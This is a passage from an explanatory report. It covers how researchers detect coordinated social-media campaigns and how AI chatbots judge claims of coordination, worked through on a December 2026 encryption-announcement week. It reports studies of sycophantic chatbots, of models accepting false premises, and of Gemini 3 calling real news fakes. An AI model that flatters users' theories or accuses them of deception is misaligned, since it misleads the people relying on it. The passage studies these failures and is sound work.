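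Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested time windows from ten seconds to a day on reposts from 14 known campaigns. Precision, the share of accounts in a detected group that belonged to the campaign, generally fell as the window widened, because the groups included more ordinary users who had reposted the same things. But short windows missed slower campaigns. Groups made up mostly of campaign accounts appeared in over 80 percent of even the short windows for a campaign from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but hardly ever for one from Armenia. The precision figures exclude windows with no such group, so they overstate how well every window length worked.

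Instead of using a sharp cutoff, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, give each match a weight that shrinks as the time between the posts grows. Someone still has to choose how fast the weight shrinks.

### Tests against known campaigns

Researchers usually test these methods on a mix of accounts that Twitter suspended between 2018 and 2021 for taking part in state-backed campaigns and ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics at the same time. The labels are imperfect because platforms mostly suspend accounts they already know how to find.

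Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine of these campaigns. They compared the links, hashtags and reposts that accounts had in common, without using the times of the posts. In the Cuban data, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1 percent of the time for the less active pair but more than 90 percent of the time for the more active pair, because accounts that post often overlap anyway.

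They measured success by the probability that the software ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, known as the AUC. Guessing scores 0.5. Their best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one. The software also works only on accounts with a long record. In another Iranian campaign, only 227 of the 2,519 accounts had enough activity to be ranked, so recall, the share of campaign accounts the software finds, could not exceed 9 percent.

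In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) used timing to look for coordination in 26 campaigns. For each pair of accounts, they measured how soon one acted on an item after the other, then compared the result with randomised times from four null models. One model scattered each account's actions evenly over the period when it was active. The strictest drew new times from those at which any account had acted on the same item, so a general surge of activity around a popular story no longer counted as evidence of coordination.

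The even scattering gave the best results. For accounts that reposted the same posts, the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.62. Under the strictest model, half of the tests showed no signal, partly because many items in the data had only two accounts acting on them, which left nothing to compare. The researchers also gave the software that scored 0.62 the number of campaign accounts to look for, which a real investigator would not have.

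Surprisingly, the cruder null model works better. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä suspect this is because the campaign accounts in these collections made no effort to keep ordinary hours, so their timing alone set them apart from the sampled users. A campaign that took more care over its timing would probably be harder to find than these scores suggest.

Small groups are also harder to find. Each pair in this method gets a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the probability of such close timing by chance, and independent accounts average zero. For a small group of k accounts among n, no test is reliable unless the group's average score is above roughly

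√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, that is 0.3 for a group of 100 and 1.2 for a group of ten.

The software returns a group even when it can't find the campaign. Under one null model, the theory predicted that detection would be impossible in 51 of the tests. In 47 of those, the software still found a group with significantly tighter connections than chance would produce, but only 15 of the groups contained clearly more campaign accounts than a random selection would. A tightly connected group on its own is therefore poor evidence of coordination.

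Comparison with ordinary users can also overturn a published claim. An earlier study reported that 13 governments coordinated their campaigns with each other. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, ran 197 tests comparing the campaign accounts with ordinary accounts from the same period, and found no significant sign of coordination between the governments. Egyptian and Emirati accounts had seemed to interact suspiciously often with Qatari ones, but ordinary users interacted in much the same way.

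Methods that look for different actions may find different accounts. In *X under Musk's leadership*, a search based on hashtags and another based on reposts each flagged about 4,000 of 3.1 million accounts, with almost no overlap. Both searches were designed to avoid false positives, so they probably missed many coordinated accounts.

### Fans, activists and newsrooms

Ordinary people who share an interest can look coordinated. Broniatowski's method connected several Facebook groups for fans of pimple-popping videos. The COVID-19 study linked 1,390 Facebook pages, groups and profiles. According to the paper, these links were not necessarily explicit coordination and might show like-minded communities that closely followed each other and the news.

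Activists may really be coordinating, and doing so openly. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US elections had 404 accounts, all of which had used an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. Such a group meets the definition of coordination if its members signed up to a common plan, but that doesn't make it deceptive. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, point out that the timing of link sharing doesn't make clear when coordination becomes inauthentic.

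News organisations also cause false alarms. Broniatowski's method flagged chains of local news pages, such as Current in Carmel and Current in Zionsville, which probably receive their articles from one office. Automatic news feeds also cause them, as do the share buttons on news websites, which produce identical messages from people who have never met.

Scheduled posts can also create false signs of coordination. Accounts that post exactly on the hour repeatedly match each other, as do press releases sent at exactly nine o'clock. Software using a null model that scatters posts evenly over time would wrongly flag two press offices that simply keep the same schedule.

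### Campaigns that change their timing

If software looks for accounts that post within 30 seconds of each other, an operator who knows this can wait 31 seconds. Because posting times are "trivially easy to change", *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) relies on regular statistical patterns in how quickly and how often pages share links. The study covers 11.2 million link posts, about 690 per page, from 16,169 of the most popular English-language pages that had mentioned at least one of eight leading US politicians. Disguising a habit across hundreds of posts should take more work than delaying a few, but the method also needs hundreds of posts to detect the habit.

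Language models also make it easy to avoid repeating a text. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had a model write fictional campaigns and inserted them into real Telegram posts about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Software that looked for synchronised posts had an AUC of at least 0.95 when a campaign's channels posted within five minutes of each other, but did no better than guessing when they spread their posts over six hours. Searches for identical text failed once each channel paraphrased the message.

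Software that compared the meaning of posts, even across languages, found every campaign that pushed its message four times a day. It was less reliable when channels posted the message once a day, each in its own style. To catch eight of ten such channels, it would also have flagged about 32 of the 195 ordinary ones, so four out of five flagged channels would have been ordinary. News aggregators and outlets that repeat the same official sources were among the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and the errors affected some political viewpoints more than others.

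The same study included a simulated Telegram in which a language model also wrote the ordinary posts. Every method failed there because the ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones do. Some ordinary channels also repeated the campaign's stories after seeing them, and the software mistook several of these channels for members of the campaign.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes real coordinated accounts that still relied on copied text and concentrated reposting. But researchers are less likely to find careful campaigns.

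*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats regular posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a sign that an agent is following its own schedule rather than being steered by a human. It divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, which gives 1 for a Poisson process, and counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous. This measure doesn't show whether two agents are working together. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports one pair of agents that appeared together on 211 posts, but that could mean that both comment on almost everything.

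Traces other than timing may be harder to disguise. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), Pote, Flammini and Menczer examined the apps that campaign accounts used to post on Twitter. They found 48 apps whose names began with "erased" and ended in a number. Campaigns linked to 12 places used these apps, which suggests that the campaigns rented the same service. Adding app data to a detection method improved it modestly but consistently. Twitter, now X, has since stopped giving researchers this information.

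### From thousands of posts to one announcement

These methods work because repetition turns a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose two unconnected accounts match on 2 percent of their posts by chance, and two coordinated accounts match on 4 percent. Over 1,000 posts, the coordinated pair would average 40 matches, while the unconnected pair would average 20 and reach 40 less than once in 10,000 times. If two rival firms had the same probabilities of matching but made only one announcement each, a match would be twice as likely with coordination as without it. That would raise a 2 percent probability of coordination to about 4 percent.

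Most news coincidences involve too few events for these methods. OpenAI's six flagship releases up to September 2026 are fewer than the eight tweets that Pacheco and colleagues required, and a merger or a resignation may happen only once. The 30-second windows don't apply to news events, because they depend on how fast links spread on Facebook. The accuracy figures don't apply either, because nobody has a large collection of news coincidences with known causes on which to test a method.

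The explanations also differ. When two accounts post in step for months, one person may well be running both, but the same person doesn't normally run rival firms.

An analyst of news can make similar comparisons, discounting matches on busy days as this software discounts popular links, and using other pairs of rivals in place of the ordinary users. Much of the procedure could work unchanged for firms that act often enough, such as airlines that change thousands of fares a week, although it could not distinguish an agreement between rivals from their use of the same pricing software.

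## How AI systems should judge a claim drawn from a timeline

Someone who notices two announcements in the same week can now ask a chatbot whether the parties coordinated the timing. The chatbot will usually search the web and answer within a minute or two. Researchers have tested most of the skills needed to judge such a question, but almost always one at a time.

### What tests of language models have found

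The simplest mistake is to assume that an earlier event caused a later one. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models extra training on text that described only the order of events, then asked whether one event had caused the other. Random guessing among the three options would pick the causal one a third of the time. Every model picked it more often than that, and the larger models did so more than the smaller ones. Further training could remove the error. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so this is evidence about older models, but a timeline consists of the same kind of information that misled them.

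A related mistake is to see an effect where the figures show none. Suppose 40 of 50 patients recover after taking a drug, and so do 40 of 50 who didn't take it. The drug made no difference, yet people who see such cases one by one often think it worked. Carro and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the evidence did not support a causal link. All the models they tested inferred links anyway. Those models had the figures for patients who did not take the drug, but a timeline of mornings when firms' announcements coincided leaves out the days when only one firm made an announcement.

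Models may also adopt the user's theory. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), Carro and colleagues asked three models to write news headlines about studies that had found only correlations. When the request assumed a cause, the models were more likely to write a headline that did too. GPT-4o mini was especially prone to this, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted it best. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) gave models a harder test, asking them to prove theorems that the researchers had secretly made false. GPT-5, the best model in the test, accepted the false theorem 29 percent of the time. Asking a model to show how two companies planned an event is similar, because the request also assumes that the claim is true.

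There is less evidence on how models handle base rates. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues had models infer a traveller's preferences from a series of flight choices. Models without special training improved little after the first choice, even though each later choice carried new information. That is a failure to update, which is not quite the same as ignoring a base rate. Textbook questions about base rates are also easier than real ones because they supply the rate. Someone who asks about two press releases doesn't supply one, so the model has to notice that it is missing and find it.

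A wrong answer matters more if people believe it, and they often do. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced 2,190 participants' belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. But in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for or against a theory the participant was unsure about. Across three experiments with 2,724 Americans, it was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies.

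Newer models are much stronger than any of these, so the percentages are not a guide to chatbots in use today. There seems to be no published test of the whole task, in which a model gets real, dated news and estimates how likely it is that the parties coordinated. Such a test would be hard to build from famous cases, because a model may remember how they turned out. A tester could get round this by giving the model the same timeline twice, once with the true dates and once with shuffled ones. If the model estimated the same likelihood of coordination both times, it would not be using the dates.

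### Errors that come from searching and from training

A person who compiles a timeline by hand at least knows they were looking for matches. When a chatbot does the searching, both it and the user may overlook that the question determined which events it found.

In the earlier example, Alder made announcements on 25 days of the year and Birch on 30, with four days in common, so 8 percent of the 51 days with any news had news from both. If a user asks a chatbot for evidence that the two firms work together, a search for both names will favour pages that mention both. It might find 90 percent of the shared days but only 10 percent of the others. On average that is 3.6 shared days and 4.7 others, so the firms now seem to coincide 43 percent of the time, even though every date is accurate. The chatbot makes this worse if it counts ten articles about one shared morning as ten pieces of evidence.

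Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested something close to this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their 557 participants had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, using examples from a chatbot. Examples based on a participant's own guess tend to confirm it, so the participant grows more confident without getting closer to the rule. An ordinary chatbot held people back about as much as one instructed to agree with them. People who saw examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule five times as often. In a simulation, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found that even a perfectly rational user could become confident in a false belief while talking to an agreeable chatbot that said nothing untrue (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*). So an instruction to be accurate helps, but the chatbot also has to search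 for things unrelated to the user's theory.

The other error is to judge an event implausible when it is only unfamiliar, because it happened after the model's training data ends. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 the date, but he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Gemini kept responding that the year was still 2024, and when he showed it news articles, it responded that he had faked them. It apologised once search was on.

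Gemini 3 had treated real evidence as signs of a deception. But an event from after the training cut-off would be equally unfamiliar whether it was real or invented, so its unfamiliarity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimated probability that it is real. A model can make a subtler version of this error when it accepts both events but has no information about the months before them. Its training data may not include a new law or deadline that explains both, so it considers only chance and a plot.

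### A procedure, tried on one week

Several announcements about encryption came out in the week of 30 November 2026. Most concerned post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by a large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one. Many of the new methods rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

| Date in Washington | Event |
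|---|---|
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers on lattice cryptography, one of them describing a new quantum attack |
| Wednesday 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography because of other, unpublished discoveries |
| Late that night | Eight technology companies support the NSA's call |
| Thursday 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the unpublished discovery is separate from Anthropic's papers |
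| Saturday 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say that they found the unpublished weaknesses and reported them to the government |

Suppose a user asks whether Monday's papers and Wednesday's alert were planned together.

#### Restate the claim

The question could be whether the alert was about Anthropic's papers, whether the companies and the government coordinated what to tell the public about the unpublished weaknesses, or whether someone chose the Monday and the Wednesday as a pair. A chatbot should separate these questions before it searches, because evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. In this case, the three questions also have different answers.

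#### Check the times at their source

Words like "today" and "overnight" in news reports refer to different dates in different places. Reuters' *'Do not ignore this': Big Tech issues encryption warning as AI advances* (2026) described the eight companies' call as coming late on Wednesday night. By then it was Thursday in London. The companies' statement would fall on the same day as the NCSC's in a timeline with British dates, and on the same day as the NSA's in one with American dates. Neither grouping is evidence of who was working with whom.

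File dates need the same care. The guidance linked from the alert by the NSA (2026) sits in a folder dated 1 December, the day after Anthropic published. That date doesn't show when the writing began, or that the agency wrote the guidance in response. The agency apparently loads its files a day ahead, because the picture on an earlier post-quantum announcement by the NSA (2026), from 1 October, also carries the previous day's date.

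#### List all six explanations

An investigator who considers only a plot and a coincidence will treat all evidence against coincidence as evidence for a plot. So the chatbot should write down something specific for each of the six explanations.

The timing could be pure chance, but there are also several possible common causes. One is a purchasing deadline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, 30 days after the alert. Rumours could have been another cause. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that rumours had been building for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used older encryption method. These rumours gave both Anthropic and the NSA a reason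 to publish soon.

Imitation would mean that the NSA spoke up because Anthropic had. If only one of them timed its announcement around the other's, the NSA might have hurried its alert out while people were paying attention, or Anthropic might have known that an alert was coming and published first. If each foresaw the other's announcement, both could have chosen their dates without communicating. They might also have agreed on the dates.

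#### Search some ordinary months

Whether two days is a surprisingly short gap depends on how often the government makes announcements like this. To find out, the chatbot should search a control period for post-quantum announcements, leaving Anthropic's name out of the query. The NSA's October announcement mentions no AI company, so a query that included the name would probably miss it.

Between 1 June and 27 November there were at least two such pushes, that announcement and an executive order in June. With two in 130 weekdays, the chance of at least one falling within two weekdays of a given date is about 8 percent. This is probably too low, because a thorough search of several agencies' press pages would find more. But neither push was as urgent as December's. If only urgent alerts count, the true figure may be much lower, and six months is too short to measure it.

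#### Count what else would have looked suspicious

The user asked about Anthropic because it published that Monday, but a paper by OpenAI or Google would have raised the same question. If each of the three companies had published one result on cryptography in the second half of the year, on unconnected dates, the chance that at least one fell that close to a government push would be about 21 percent. The chatbot can't know every pairing that would have prompted the question, but it can use even a low estimate of their number to judge whether the original figure means much. Here, the estimate suggests that the two-day gap would be weak evidence even without any other information about the week.

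#### Look for evidence that fits only some explanations

The most useful evidence is the subject matter of the documents, and much of it was available on Wednesday. More articles about the coincidence would add nothing. Anthropic's attack targeted ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new standards at the centre of the government's encryption plans. The NSA was telling people to adopt those standards faster, which would be a very odd response to a possible weakness in them.

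The attack also did not call for urgency. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who had early access to the results, found that the attack needed vastly more computation than known attacks. Martin gives the panel's figure as far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The NSA also wrote that "companies", in the plural, had disclosed discoveries affecting systems "currently in use". The phrase "currently in use" is less helpful than it looks, because ML-KEM already protects much web traffic.

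Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, then said that the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI also called the two unrelated and confirmed that the NSA had been referring to the weaknesses they reported. These confirmations are not fully independent, because Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner, and the companies were describing their own conduct. But their statements agree with the documents, which anyone can check.

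There is much less evidence about the choice of dates. Anthropic had given its results to several members of the review panel on 16 November, so it had been preparing to publish for at least two weeks. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes a report that the eight companies, including Anthropic, acted after private briefings. This shows that Anthropic was in contact with officials around Wednesday, but not that anyone discussed Monday. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. Anthropic is unlikely to have been surprised if it had helped to pick Wednesday. VandeHei doesn't say who told him this, so the report should lower the probability that the two dates were agreed without ruling it out.

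#### Give a probability and say what would change it

Stating a probability stops readers from taking "possible" to mean "probable", and saying what evidence would change it lets them know what to look for next. Bayes' rule gives the probability, but most of the inputs are judgements, so the result should be rounded.

| Claim | Probability | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The alert was about Anthropic's papers | Under 5% | An NSA document that gives the papers as the reason |
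| Companies and government coordinated the disclosure of the unpublished weaknesses | Over 95% | A retraction by the companies |
| Someone chose the Monday and the Wednesday as a pair | About 25% | Messages from before 30 November that set, or discuss, both dates |

The last figure is higher than a two-day gap alone would justify. The main reason is that Anthropic and the government were already discussing what to disclose about cryptography and when, and the lattice papers could easily have come up.

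These figures are for 6 December. Less was known on the morning of Thursday 3 December, and Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* includes a good example of what to say at such a moment. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three possible reasons for the warnings: a new way to attack today's encryption, a better method of attacking it with a quantum computer, and an improvement in correcting quantum computers' errors. He added that nothing public made any of them more or less plausible. Two days later the companies wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which makes error correction an unlikely explanation, but they still did not reveal whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

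### Three answers to the same question

A chatbot that had followed these steps by 6 December might reply:

> There was some coordination. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the US government on what to disclose, and when, about weaknesses they had found in current encryption. The NSA's alert on Wednesday was about those weaknesses, while Anthropic's papers on Monday described a different and so far purely theoretical attack on newer standards. I think it's unlikely, perhaps one chance in four, that anyone picked the two dates together, since the NSA reportedly acted sooner than the companies expected. I haven't seen any planning records from either side, so that estimate could easily change, most of all if a message from before Monday mentioned both dates.

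A credulous chatbot could use many of the same facts:

> Yes, and the timing shows it. Anthropic showed its results to selected experts on 16 November and published them on the 30th. Two days later the NSA issued a warning, and that night eight technology giants joined in after private briefings. Anthropic admits that it consulted closely with the government. The papers revealed only half of a discovery that has already broken the encryption protecting your bank account.

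The middle three sentences are accurate. But the reply uses the briefings and the consultation as evidence about the papers, when they concerned the unpublished weaknesses. It then adds a claim about banks for which nobody has produced evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, found the same fear spreading online that week because officials and companies had given so few details.

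A dismissive reply sounds more responsible:

> No. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed that the two are separate. Technology companies and governments make announcements about encryption all the time, and there is no evidence of coordination. It's natural to see patterns in unrelated events.

The NCSC confirmed only that the discoveries were separate. Anthropic was involved in both, and it had been consulting the government about when to disclose one of them. On Wednesday, "there is no evidence" would have been a careless way to say that no evidence had been published, and by Saturday it was false. This reply is also harder to catch than the credulous one because it makes no startling claim that a reader might want to check.

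### What each mistake costs

How much evidence a chatbot needs should depend on what the user plans to do, as it does for courts and newspapers. Someone who wants to know which press office to call needs less than someone who is about to accuse a named official. But a chatbot often can't tell which of them is asking. It also gives similar answers to many people in private conversations, so an error may reach a large audience without anyone else seeing it. Unlike a newspaper, which can print a correction for the same readers, a chatbot usually has no way to contact the people it misled.

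False reassurance can do as much harm as a false alarm. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a hospital is told the alert was a meaningless coincidence and delays changing its encryption for two years, it can't recover any records copied in the meantime. A false alarm does a different kind of harm, such as customers rushing to empty their accounts because they think their bank's encryption has failed.

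In this case a chatbot can avoid much of both harms by separating the practical advice from the question of who planned what. The review panel, the NSA and the NCSC all recommended moving to post-quantum cryptography. That advice would be the same if the timing had been a coincidence, so the hospital can follow it without knowing why the alert came out on a Wednesday.

### Whether caution favours the powerful

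Governments and large companies hold most of the records that could prove coordination, and they decide when to release them. A chatbot that waits for documents will tend to side with them, or at least recognize coordination late. VandeHei wrote that the talks between the labs and the government had gone on since the summer and stayed secret for months. He also reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause this work, and that it had rejected or pulled back several models while keeping this heavier regulation out of public view. A user who guessed in September that AI companies and the NSA were secretly discussing encryption would have been right, but a chatbot that followed the procedure above would probably have rated the guess unlikely.

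That is a real drawback, which a procedure that relies on public evidence can reduce but not remove. Missing documents count against a claim only to the extent that someone could have found them. In September nobody outside the NSA could search its files, so the lack of documents was almost no evidence against the claim. A chatbot can say that a claim is unproven, name who holds the records, and report whether they have refused to release them, which is more informative than saying "there is no evidence." It should also treat an official denial as a statement from an interested party.

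The objection also overlooks how often the powerful accuse the weak. Governments accuse protesters of taking orders from abroad, and companies describe their critics as an organised campaign. Some people attributed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher at Anthropic, to a hidden movement. A chatbot that accepted claims from timing more readily would have accepted that one too, so the standard has to be the same whoever makes the accusation.

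A chatbot's own maker may be one of the parties. If a user asks Claude about the encryption week, Claude is judging the company that made it. It should say so and rely where it can on sources outside Anthropic. The user could also ask another developer's system, but ChatGPT and Gemini wouldn't help much here because VandeHei named OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google among the companies that had been talking to the NSA.
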